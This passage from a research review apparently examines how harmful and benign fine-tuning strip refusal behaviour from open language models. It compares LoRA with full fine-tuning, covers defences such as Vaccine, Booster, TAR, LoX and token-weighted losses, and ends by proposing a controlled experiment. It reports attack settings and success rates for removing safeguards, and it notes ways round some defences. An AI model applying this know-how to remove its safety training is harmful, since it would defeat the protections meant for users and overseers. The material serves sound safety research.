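The best-known figures come from Qi and colleagues (2023). They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of ten, and asked GPT-4 to rate its replies to 330 harmful requests. Before the attack, 0.3% of the replies received the worst rating. Training on ten harmful examples (5 steps) raised the share to 50.0%, 50 examples (25 steps) raised it to 80.3%, and 100 examples (50 steps) raised it to 80.0%.

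The damage had evidently levelled off by 25 steps. A test only at 50 steps would not distinguish this model from one that had stayed safe for 40 steps. However, the figures don't isolate the effect of more steps, because the larger attacks also used more examples.

Qi and colleagues also trained on ten examples with no openly harmful content, and after three steps 54.2% of the replies received the worst rating. One epoch of Alpaca, a general instruction dataset of about 50,000 examples, raised the share only to 16.1% after roughly 390 steps. The Alpaca run used a lower learning rate and much larger batches.

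These results came from one model family and a few fixed settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights against nine attacks. They ran 40 trials per model and fine-tuning attack to find the best settings, using batches of 16 and between 16 and 1,024 steps. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, by no more than 10%. This limit matters because an attack can also ruin a model's general abilities. Without it, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the exam from 59% to 18%.

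StrongREJECT was used to measure harm by giving each reply a score from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a specific, convincing answer to a harmful request scores close to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence scored 0.86 to 0.90 in the worst case and averaged 0.82 to 0.85 over the malicious attacks.

Larger models were no more resistant to the attacks. In 30 trials with LoRA and 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-weight models from the same families reached 0.81 and 0.83. A larger model may score higher because it gives more capable answers once it complies. The same effect makes small models look safer than they are. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after the attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and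 10%).

### What remains of safety training after an attack

The most informative comparison in *TamperBench* is between chat models and the base models they were made from, because a base model has had little or no safety training and its refusal rate indicates what to expect when none of that training survives. After the malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of harmful requests, and so did its base model. In the 1-billion-weight pair, the chat model refused 12% and the base model 20%.

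Qwen3 models kept slightly more of their safety. After the attacks, the 4-billion-weight chat model refused 15% of requests, compared with 9% for its base model, but the figures for the 8-billion-weight pair were 11% and 10%. Some base models also refuse requests before any attack, so they are an imperfect stand-in for models with no safety training. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from the untouched Qwen3-4B base model and counted four refusals.

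If the attack removes almost all of a model's safety behavior, the method of the original safety training can hardly affect the final score. It could still affect how long the attack takes, but this experiment doesn't measure that. The search includes budgets of up to 1,024 steps, so a model that lost its safety behavior after 16 steps could end with the same score as one that lost it after 500. The results give only an upper limit on the number of steps needed.

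The choice of attack can greatly change how many training steps a defence withstands, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Developers often reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

The safety training of the released models is also poorly documented. Qi and colleagues describe Llama-2-7B-Chat's training as instruction tuning followed by rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which included safety data. Hossain and colleagues say that the Llama models received substantial safety training but that the details for Mistral and Qwen are unknown. Neither account establishes that the developers updated all the weights. Altaf's measurements of released pairs make full fine-tuning likely, since the updates used over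 90% of their available directions by the loosest count. But a developer could have added an adapter at one stage and merged it into the weights, and the updates from other stages would mask it.

### The same model attacked both ways

Averaged over the 21 models in *TamperBench*, harmful full fine-tuning scored 0.82 and harmful LoRA training scored 0.81. The LoRA attacks used ranks from 8 to 64 on all the attention and MLP matrices. Each method had its own search for the best learning rate, so a poorly chosen rate is unlikely to be masking a large difference. The attack that most often did best also used LoRA and averaged 0.84. Low rank evidently didn't hinder this attack much, but it trained on different data, so its lead doesn't show that low rank helps an attacker.

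Hsu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. All the runs below trained it on the same 100 harmful examples for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005.

| Model | Attack success rate | Harmfulness (1 to 5) | Conversation quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 3.03% | 1.06 | 6.31 |
| After LoRA | 95.76% | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| After full fine-tuning | 95.45% | 4.71 | 4.33 |

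The full fine-tuning and LoRA attacks did almost the same damage, though full fine-tuning left the model slightly more harmful and slightly worse at ordinary conversation. Both success rates are close to the maximum, so one attack could have reached that level much sooner than the other. Both attacks used the same learning rate, which should have put LoRA at a disadvantage, but none was visible by the hundredth step.

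The LoRA run also bears on the cancellation argument, which says that a low-rank attack can subtract only part of a safety update that uses many directions. Hsu and colleagues put adapters on only two of the seven large matrices in each layer, both in the attention mechanism. The attack left in place whatever Meta's safety training had changed in the other five, yet the model stopped refusing. The attack must have changed how the model used those five matrices without reversing what safety training had done to them.

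This is better evidence against the argument than the averages in *TamperBench*. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured updates with stable ranks between 40 and 100. A rank-64 adapter can in principle cancel a large part of such an update, so the success of rank-64 adapters doesn't rule out cancellation. A rank-8 adapter can cancel much less of the update in the matrices it modifies, and none of it in other matrices.

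Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that even a rank-one change to the weight matrices can remove refusal from released chat models. A rank-one change can cancel at most 1% to 2.5% of the squared Frobenius norm of an update with a stable rank of 40 to 100. If the updates of released models have similar stable ranks, an attacker can remove refusal without cancelling much of the update.

A high-rank safety update might still delay a low-rank attack without stopping it. One measurement after 100 steps cannot rule out a delay.

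### Erosion without an attack

The two methods also did similar damage in an experiment meant to make models safer. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They then trained smaller chat models for two epochs to imitate these mostly safe replies, but the smaller models unexpectedly became less safe.

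The damage was greatest for Gemma-2-2B-IT. Its rate of unsafe answers on a separate set of 3,150 prompts rose from 5.0% to 21.6% with rank-16 LoRA and to 19.8% with full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which is close to the usual ratio between the two methods' best learning rates. The 1.8-point gap is probably noise, because LoRA runs with different random seeds averaged 19.73%, almost the same as full fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 1.10 points.

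Changing the data made a larger difference. About a third of o1-mini's replies carefully discussed sensitive subjects instead of plainly refusing. After Zhang and colleagues removed these, LoRA training raised Gemma's rate only to 11.96%. It made the other two models safer, lowering the rate from 12.5% to 5.9% for a Llama model and from 5.7% to 4.03% for a Qwen model. The smaller dataset also meant less training, which might explain part of the improvement for Gemma. But less training on the same kind of data would not explain why the other two models became safer.

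LoRA and full fine-tuning do not always erode safety equally. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples did far more damage than LoRA, although the settings also differed. Harmless data do not directly train the model to comply with harmful requests, so the damage may depend more on how far and in which directions the weights drift. When the data reward compliance and the attacker can choose the settings, either method is enough to remove safety.

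All these comparisons vary the method used for the later training. They show that an attacker gains little from using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, but they cannot show whether a developer who used full fine-tuning for the original safety training would make that safety more robust.

### Safety installed with LoRA

Other experiments start from a base model, so the researchers know exactly how it was made safe. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, using rank-8 adapters on the attention matrices. This training took 20,000 steps (50 epochs in batches of five) at a learning rate of 0.001. They then merged the adapters into the weights and trained new ones on a customer's task, usually labelling 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative, with some harmful examples mixed in. This second round took 4,000 steps at a learning rate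 of 0.00001.

A moderation model classified replies to 500 harmful requests that neither round of training had included. The harmful score is the percentage of replies it classified as unsafe.

| Harmful share of the later data | With safety training | Without safety training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 34.2 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 65.6 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 81.0 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 77.6 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 79.2 |

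When the later data contained harmful examples, the safety training still made a difference of 16 to 28 points after 4,000 steps, whereas the effect of safety training seems to have vanished in the Llama models in *TamperBench*. The low figure of 34.2 for the model without safety training is misleading, because that model had learned from the film reviews to answer in single words and so rarely said anything harmful or useful.

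But the model's safety was weak from the start. Nearly half its replies were unsafe even when the later training data contained no harmful examples, and Huang and colleagues concluded that such data did little to undo the safety training. If safety counts as removed when a model fulfils half of all harmful requests, this model almost met that threshold before any attack. Mou and colleagues got much firmer refusals with LoRA, although they started from a chat model that was already fairly safe and used a different test.

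Overfitting may explain the weakness. Huang and colleagues tracked the loss on the original safe answers during the second round. In a run whose safety training was close to ordinary training, it rose from 0.0040 to 0.0437. If this is the usual per-token average, the model still gave the tokens of those answers a typical probability of about 96%. Yet its harmful score on new requests was 54.4, so it had kept the memorized answers but did not reliably answer other requests safely.

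### The nearest thing to a time course

Huang and colleagues also found that the loss on the safe answers began to rise after about 1,500 steps of the later training. The model's internal activity on the same requests began to drift from its earlier state at about step 1,000. The researchers interpret this drift as the cause of the damage, but the same change in the weights could equally have caused both the drift and the rise in loss.

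A second experiment varied the amount of further training data while keeping 5% of it harmful. The step counts are calculated from 20 epochs with a batch size of five.

| Later examples | Steps | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 49.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 52.8 |
| 1,500 | 6,000 | 54.6 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 57.6 |
| 2,500 | 10,000 | 61.4 |

Safety fell slowly, by about 1.5 points per 1,000 steps. The number of different harmful examples also rose, from 25 to 125, so longer training may not be the only cause. The slow decline partly reflects the low learning rate that Huang and colleagues chose for the second round, so it doesn't show that safety trained with LoRA is durable.

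During safety training, their proposed defence, Vaccine, disturbs the model's internal activity in the most damaging direction and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. It uses adapters of rank 8, as in ordinary training. When 10% of the further training data was harmful, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 55.2 to 48.2. Most of that advantage was there without any harmful data, when Vaccine lowered the score from 48.6 to 42.4. The protected model was safer throughout, but its safety did not erode more slowly. Between no harmful data and a share of 20%, the score rose by 14.2 points with Vaccine and by 11.4 with ordinary safety training.

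### One adapter or two

Huang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to keep the safety adapter separate from the customer's. In one version, the second round of training continued with the same adapter that had learned the refusals. In the other, they merged that adapter into the weights and started a new one. All the models had ordinary safety training, with these harmful scores:

| Later task | One shared adapter | Two separate adapters |
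|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58.2 | 55.7 |
| News topics | 59.0 | 53.4 |
| School mathematics | 70.6 | 77.6 |

Two adapters were better for film reviews, by 2.5 points, and for news topics, but worse for mathematics, by 7 points. With 500 test requests, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3 points if the samples are independent, so the film review result could easily be chance. The other two differences are larger but in opposite directions.

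Rank gives little reason to expect a consistent difference between reusing the safety adapter and adding a new one. A shared adapter limits the total change from the base model to rank 8, while two adapters allow rank 16, but in either case the second round of training could undo the safety update completely. A new rank-8 adapter can subtract the old one, and a shared adapter can return to zero. The two versions differ mainly in where the second round starts. The shared adapter already contains the directions that safety training used, so new training changes them from the first step, while a new adapter starts with random directions.

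The experiment doesn't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning as ways of installing safety, because in every run the safety came from a rank-8 adapter.

### Defended models

*TamperBench* includes a few more models that probably belong with these. Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released, and applied seven defences themselves. They give a LoRA rank for only one defence, Booster, which they trained with ranks between 8 and 64. During safety training, Booster penalizes the model if a single step of harmful training would make it much better at giving harmful answers.

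Booster provides nearly all of the Llama-3-8B base model's safety, so this is a case of safety installed with LoRA. Even after Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings, a full-strength LoRA attack reached a score of at least 0.82. The attack also reached at least 0.82 on the Booster versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which also had safety training from their developers.

The results differed under a weaker attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. The score for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with tuned Booster settings, and the score for the Llama base model fell from 0.56 to 0.41. A defence can therefore appear nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on the strength of the attack. This attack used both fewer steps and a much smaller share of harmful data, so we cannot tell which made it easier to withstand.

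TAR preserved the most refusals of any defence. It simulates attacks during safety training and teaches the model to stay safe after them. The released TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests after the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from failing to answer in the requested format, but the score rose only to 0.24 when another model graded the answers by their content.

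### Step counts side by side

The table below summarizes the main results. "By the developer" means that the makers of a released model did its safety training, probably by full fine-tuning.

| Source | Safety training | Later training | Steps and learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, by the developer | Full, 10 harmful examples | 5 at 0.00005 | Worst-rated replies: 0.3% to 50.0% |
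| Same | Same | Full, 100 harmful examples | 50 at 0.00005 | Worst-rated replies: 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Hsu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, by the developer | LoRA, 100 harmful examples | 100 at 0.00005 | No refusal: 3.0% to 95.8% |
| Same | Same | Full, 100 harmful examples | 100 at 0.00005 | No refusal: 3.0% to 95.5% |
| Same | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by the developer | LoRA, 100 harmful examples | 100 at 0.001 | No refusal: 7.3% to 94.9% |
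| Hossain and colleagues | 21 base, chat and defended models | Full or LoRA, harmful data | 16 to 1,024, best of 40 trials | Average score: 0.82 (full), 0.81 (LoRA) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B-IT, by the developer | Full or LoRA, mostly safe replies | Two epochs at 0.00002 (full) or 0.0002 (LoRA) | Unsafe replies: 5.0% to 19.8% (full) or 21.6% (LoRA) |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, rank-8 LoRA | LoRA, 10% harmful examples | 4,000 at 0.00001 | Unsafe replies: 55.2%, compared with 48.6% after harmless data |
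| Hossain and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, LoRA with Booster | LoRA, harmful data | 16 to 1,024, best of 40 trials | Score of at least 0.82 |

None of these experiments trained the same refusals into copies of one model by both methods and then counted the steps until the refusals failed, so the table cannot show which method's safety lasts longer. Comparing the first row with the row for Huang and colleagues does not show that safety trained with LoRA lasts hundreds of times longer, because the 4,000-step experiment used a learning rate five times lower and data that were 90% harmless, and its model had never refused reliably.

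The amount of safety training also differs. Huang and colleagues used 2,000 examples, whereas Meta's programme for Llama-2 was far larger and included reinforcement learning. *LoX* found that more safety examples can slow the loss of safety during further training, so a difference between these rows could come from the amount of safety training rather than from rank.

The studies also measure outcomes differently. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply contains none of a list of refusal phrases. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Alpaca data, its attack success rate was 86.67%, but GPT-4 rated the average harmfulness of its replies at only 2.25 out of 5. Many replies contained no refusal but little harmful content. Qi and colleagues count only replies with the worst harmfulness rating, so the same model could appear to have lost most of its safety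 by one measure and much less by the other.

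## Interventions: changing the shape of the safety update or its objective

The attack experiments used each model's existing safety training or applied safety training in one fixed way, so they can't show whether a different kind of safety update would have lasted longer. Interventions can test this. They can also separate the effects of rank, update size and the firmness of the refusals, which tend to change together. For example, if researchers strengthen a few directions of a finished update without new training data and the refusals last longer, the data can't explain the difference. An intervention can isolate a cause this way only if it changes one factor, and most of the interventions below change at least two.

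Researchers have modified the finished weights, restricted which neurons safety training can change, and changed the training examples and loss. Under the cause reading, the shape and location of the update should matter, while under the symptom reading, the examples and loss should matter.

### Strengthening a few directions

*LoX* describes an edit to the weights that needs no training. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on up to 65,600 preference pairs. They mention no adapter, and about 7% of the update's squared size lay outside its 2,000 strongest directions, so this was almost certainly full fine-tuning. They then edited the weights in three steps:

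1. Subtract the base model's weights from the safety-trained weights to get $\Delta W$, and find its singular directions.
2. Find the smallest number $k$ of top directions that, added to the base model alone, bring the attack success rate within one percentage point of the full update's.
3. Add those directions a second time, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\,P_k\,\Delta W.$$

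Here $P_k$ keeps only the part of the update in its $k$ strongest output directions. For the model trained on 65,600 pairs, six directions were enough to reproduce the refusals. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the edit made these directions 2.25 times as strong.

The researchers trained the edited and unedited models further and tested each on 100 harmful requests. After training on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the attack success rate was 7% with the edit and 52% without it. After 100 steps on harmful examples, it was 9% with the edit and 63% without it. The edit barely affected how well the model learned school mathematics (36.5% accuracy with the edit, 37.1% without it).

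The protection was less reliable in other tests. One attack used ten examples that teach the model to call itself absolutely obedient. The edit cut this attack's average success rate from 84.3% to 42.3%, but the rates in the three runs were 12%, 38% and 77%. On a model trained with only 22,500 preference pairs, the edit raised the attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. The edit also gave no protection during mathematics training at a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the usual rate.

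Neither the cause reading nor the symptom reading fits these results in its simplest form. If low rank made safety weak, the edit should have made it weaker, because it concentrates the update further. In the earlier example of an update with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, making the strongest direction 2.25 times as strong lowers the stable rank from 2 to 1.2. Under the symptom reading, the gain would have to come from the data or the objective, and the edit changed neither. The results fit better with the other half of the cause reading, that safety depends on a small part of the weights. They also fit the third possibility, that a larger update or firmer refusals make safety last.

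### Direction, rank or size

The researchers also varied $k$ and $\alpha$, which makes it possible to compare edits that enlarged the update by similar amounts. If the top $k$ directions hold a share $s_k$ of the update's squared size, the edit multiplies the update size by

$$\sqrt{1 + s_k\left[(1+\alpha)^2 - 1\right]}.$$

The share was about 37% for the top 100 directions and 65% for the top 500. The sizes below are approximate because they are calculated from these averages. The success rates are for the ten-example attack, averaged over three runs.

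| Directions strengthened | α | Update size (original = 1) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 84.3% |
| Top 6 | 1.25 | At most 1.27 | 42.3% |
| Top 100 | 1 | 1.45 | 7.3% |
| Top 500 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 49.6% |
| All | 0.5 | 1.50 | 51.0% |
| All | 1 | 2.00 | 84.7% |

The update's size alone can't explain this pattern. Three of the edits made the update about 1.5 times as large, but the attack succeeded far less often when the increase was in the top 100 directions. Doubling the whole update gave no protection. The weaker directions may contain mostly noise, which would also explain why strengthening all of them made the model produce nonsense sooner. However, 7.3% was the best result among 15 settings, and the same 100 directions with $\alpha = 1.25$ gave 37.6%, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

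The edit may work by making refusals firmer. Before any further training, the edited model often answered harmful requests with a single word, such as "No", and its helpfulness score fell from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5. Both models had attack success rates at or near zero, so a test of 100 requests could not show which one refused more firmly. The researchers also mapped attack success around the two models and found that the edited one was farther from the region where refusals fail. If this distance protects the model, a higher learning rate should cancel the advantage, as it did with mathematics.

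Broken output is a less likely explanation because, after Dolly training, the edited model was still much safer than the unedited one and at least as helpful (2.23 compared with 2.07).

### Why more safety data helped

To study the effect of the amount of data, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on four sets of preference pairs and then on mathematics. The attack success rate afterwards was 53% for 22,500 pairs, 32% for 32,800, 36% for 45,000 and 15% for 65,600. The paper also gives 33% and 47% for the smallest set, and 11% for the largest. More data didn't always help. The ten-example attack was more successful on the Llama model trained on the largest set than on the one trained on the smallest, and a Mistral model kept more of its safety after mathematics training when it had first been trained on the smaller of two sets.

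One proposed explanation for the loss of safety is that later training counteracts the strongest safety directions. The evidence is that these directions made up a smaller share of the total change from the base model after mathematics training. But that share would also fall if the mathematics training added a large, unrelated change and left the safety directions unchanged.

Their figures fit this simpler account closely. Let $R$ be the size of the part of the change in the top $k$ safety directions, divided by the size of the whole change. If the mathematics update is $f$ times as large as the safety update and points in random directions, then

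$$R_{\text{after}}^2 \approx \frac{R_{\text{before}}^2 + f^2 c_k}{1+f^2},$$

where $c_k$ is the share of a random update's squared size that falls in $k$ output directions. For the largest set, $f = 1.45$ gives 0.22, 0.37, 0.53 and 0.76 for $k$ = 10, 100, 500 and 2,000. The measured values, rounded to two decimals, are the same. This calculation is not in the paper, and it uses averages over all the matrices, so it could miss a small amount of counteraction.

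The same calculation suggests why more data helped. For the smallest set, the best fit is about $f = 2.3$. If the mathematics updates were equally large, the largest set produced a safety update about 1.6 times the size of the smallest set's. Training on the largest set also took roughly 1,540 steps, compared with 530 for the smallest. The gain could therefore come from more varied examples, longer training or a larger update, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

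### Confining the update to refusal neurons

If safety is weak because it occupies a small part of the model, confining it to an even smaller part should make it weaker. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) confined safety training to a small set of neurons, a "refusal circuit", although their aim was to preserve the model's other abilities. They treated each row of an MLP matrix as a neuron and searched for the circuit before safety training. They kept the weights frozen and learned which neurons to switch on, looking for a small set that would produce refusals by itself, while the rest of the model would comply with harmful requests.

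The circuits contained about 1% of the MLP neurons or fewer. Their method, Safety Circuit Alignment, then trains a LoRA adapter whose changes to all other neurons are set to zero:

$$W' = W + M\,BA.$$

$M$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in the circuit and a 0 for every other neuron. The adapter had rank 16 with or without this mask, so the mask changes where the update applies but not its maximum rank. Yu and colleagues compared the masked adapter with an adapter of the same rank on all the MLP and attention matrices, and with one confined to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives attack success rates (%) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

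| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary LoRA | Random neurons | Refusal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, refusals | 50.31 | 16.98 | 18.87 | 5.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, preferences | 50.31 | 16.98 | 6.92 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusals | 33.96 | 0.63 | 20.75 | 6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preferences | 33.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, refusals | 39.62 | 0.63 | 9.43 | 2.52 |
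| Mistral-7B-Instruct, preferences | 39.62 | 16.35 | 37.74 | 7.55 |

Choosing refusal neurons instead of random ones clearly helped, with an average attack success rate 7 to 15 points lower across four training runs per model. But ordinary LoRA was safer than the confined version when Qwen and Mistral were trained on refusals. Yu and colleagues also tested all three models trained on refusals with 200 harmful requests from the XSTest benchmark that superficially resemble harmless ones, and ordinary LoRA was safer on each model. On Llama, 62.0% of these requests succeeded against the confined version and 50.5% against ordinary LoRA. The models seem to have learned a narrower kind of refusal from the confined update.

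It did less damage to other abilities than ordinary LoRA. After training on refusals, the Llama model refused 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 18.8% after ordinary LoRA. Its school mathematics score fell from 50.3 to 48.9, while ordinary LoRA lowered it to 45.8. However, choosing the neurons at random preserved these abilities about as well: the model refused 2.8% of harmless requests and scored 49.1 in mathematics. Changing few neurons probably protected the model's abilities, whichever neurons they were, while the choice of neurons made it safer.

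Yu and colleagues show that a localized update can produce firm refusals on ordinary harmful requests. They report no fine-tuning attack, so their result is not direct evidence of how long confined safety lasts. The cause reading predicts that an attack would remove these refusals sooner than refusals spread over the whole model, while the symptom reading predicts no difference if the refusals are equally firm.

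Another of their experiments shows that refusal can depend heavily on a few neurons. When they switched off the circuit in Llama-3-8B before safety training, the model's refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 55% to zero. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it to 38%. The search was designed to find neurons whose removal makes the model comply, so part of this effect comes from how the neurons were selected.

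Separate searches also found different circuits. Any two shared 26% of the neurons that appeared in either, or about 41% of each circuit if they were equally large. Switching off one circuit was enough to end the refusals, so the others can't be independent backups. The shared neurons may be the ones that matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, cautions that finding localized refusal components does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

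### Teaching a model to refuse after a harmful opening

Changing the examples tests the symptom reading more directly. In their 2024 paper on the first few tokens, Qi and colleagues first measured how quickly refusals disappear when Llama-2-7B-Chat is trained on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64 at a learning rate of 0.00002. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest for the first few tokens of each reply, where the model gave the harmful answer the lowest probability, and the model's behaviour also changed most there.

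They also found that the Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when they started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", with no further training. Safety training can therefore make a model appear safe by making such an opening likely and changing little else.

To make the safety deeper, they trained the chat model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. For a request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, the new loss is

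$$-\log p(r \mid x,\, h_{\le k}),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives ordinary refusal training, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. They used 256 such examples and mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the original model's own answers, to preserve its other abilities.

Lyu and colleagues give a reason why this should work. They argue that the training signal at late positions stays weak over many steps because the model's predictions there remain close to the base model's. But the base model assigns a very low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so the refusal's first token receives a large gradient even if it is the fiftieth token of the reply.

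When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the model given the new training. With 40 tokens supplied, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model also lost less safety during benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still removed its refusals, although the attack success rate was lower than the original model's in several cases.

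Qi and colleagues describe no adapter, so they apparently trained all the weights. If Meta did the same for the original model, robustness rose without a change in parameterization, as the symptom reading predicts. But the original model had less safety training in total, and the same number of additional steps on ordinary refusals might also have made it more durable. The result could also fit the cause reading if the new examples spread the safety update over more directions, which could be tested by measuring the update's singular values.

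### Protecting the opening during later training

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues left the safety training alone and changed the loss used in later fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the usual gradient for token $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log\frac{p(y_t)}{p_0(y_t)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the token's current probability and $p_0$ its probability before fine-tuning. As training makes a token more likely, its weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Suppose a token has become about 7.4 times as likely, which adds 2 to its log-probability. The weight is then 0.54 for the first token ($\beta_t = 0.5$), 0.04 for the second to fifth ($\beta_t = 2$) and 0.90 for all later ones ($\beta_t = 0.1$).

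After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the new one. For the Gemma chat model, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. Both models could still learn useful tasks with the new loss, although Llama's mathematics score reached only 37.4%, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary loss.

This is stronger evidence than the experiment with harmful openings, because the starting model and the attack data were the same under both losses. It shows that ordinary fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing the first few tokens. The new loss doesn't limit the rank of the attacker's update, so the protection doesn't come from restricting rank itself. The cause reading could still hold if the weights that control the opening occupy only a few directions.

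The method helps as a defence only when the model's owner controls the fine-tuning, as in a company's fine-tuning service. An attacker with a copy of the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss instead. The method therefore doesn't show that the original safety training can be made more durable against every attack.

### Training the later positions

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also argues that safety training concentrates its gradients on early positions, because late tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradient, and because early tokens affect every later prediction. Both reasons apply to any text a model learns to write. If they were the main cause, models should also struggle to learn the ends of long mathematical answers. Lyu and colleagues' explanation is more specific to refusals, because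 it depends on the later words being easy to predict once the refusal has started.

Bach and colleagues' evidence is also indirect. They counted tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, and treated them as signs of incomplete safety training. But each model's probabilities add up to 1, so whenever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability. The count therefore measures how the models differ, not what safety training failed to change. They also compared a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so part of the difference may come from the version change.

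Their training method is still a useful test. It penalizes high scores for the 100 tokens that the base model favours most, and trains the model to imitate a teacher with the scores

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{safe}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}} = z_{\text{safe}} + 0.2\,(z_{\text{safe}} - z_{\text{base}}).$$

The teacher amplifies the difference between the safe model and the base model by 20%. LoX similarly amplifies the difference in the weights, so firmer refusals could explain both results.

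Bach and colleagues applied this training to four released chat models, then fine-tuned the original and modified versions in the same way on Dolly, using a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The additional safety training lowered the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning from 21.4% to 4.4% on Llama-2, from 25.3% to 12.3% on Llama-3.1, from 24.7% to 13.8% on Qwen-2.5 and from 10.7% to 4.7% on Qwen-3. The paper doesn't make clear whether that safety training used an adapter. It also tests only benign fine-tuning in this experiment, so the models might still lose their refusals after fine-tuning on harmful data, as Qi and colleagues' models did.

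On the symptom reading, these gains come from teaching safe behaviour at positions that the original training neglected. But the new method also added harmful prompts and several epochs of training that the comparison models didn't receive. On Llama-2, Qi and colleagues' examples gave the same rate as the new method after Dolly training, 4.4%. The two methods use quite different losses, so the result may come from what they share. Both teach safety deeper into the reply and add safety training to a model that already refuses.

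The output format can also deepen the effect of safety training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment and commits to a decision before it replies. Safety training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, rather than mainly in the first few tokens, and changed them most around the decision. Yet overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe. A model's safety may therefore depend heavily on one token even when safety training affects many, and an attacker might need to change only the decision.

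## The controlled comparisons that are missing

No study published by October 2026 appears to have trained the same safety behavior into models with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, then tried to remove it from both by further training. Mou and colleagues, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman, trained the same refusals into models each way, but neither group tried to remove them by further training. The studies that intervened on safety updates did not make this comparison either.

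Combining results from separate papers won't replace a controlled comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of pre-training data, lists earlier fine-tuning attacks and warns that their models, data, batch sizes and other settings differ. It also lists how long each attack ran, which was sometimes much longer than the attack needed to succeed. One team would have to run the whole comparison on one model.

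### The core experiment

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a base model on ordinary instructions that contain no refusals, so that it answers whatever it is asked. Every later run starts from this checkpoint.
2. Train refusals into copies of it by full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks 1, 8, 64 and 256. Use the same requests, refusals and loss for all of them, and tune the learning rate for each method.
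3. Merge each adapter into the weights.
4. Attack every model with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and record how its refusals decline.

The comparison should start from a base model because a released chat model already refuses, and an attack on it would have to remove the company's safety training as well as the experiment's. The adapters should cover all the attention and MLP matrices, and full fine-tuning should leave the remaining weights frozen, so that both methods change the same parts of the model. The safety adapter should be merged into the model's weights, because an attacker could delete a separate adapter file and remove the refusals without any training.

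### Why equal refusal rates are not enough

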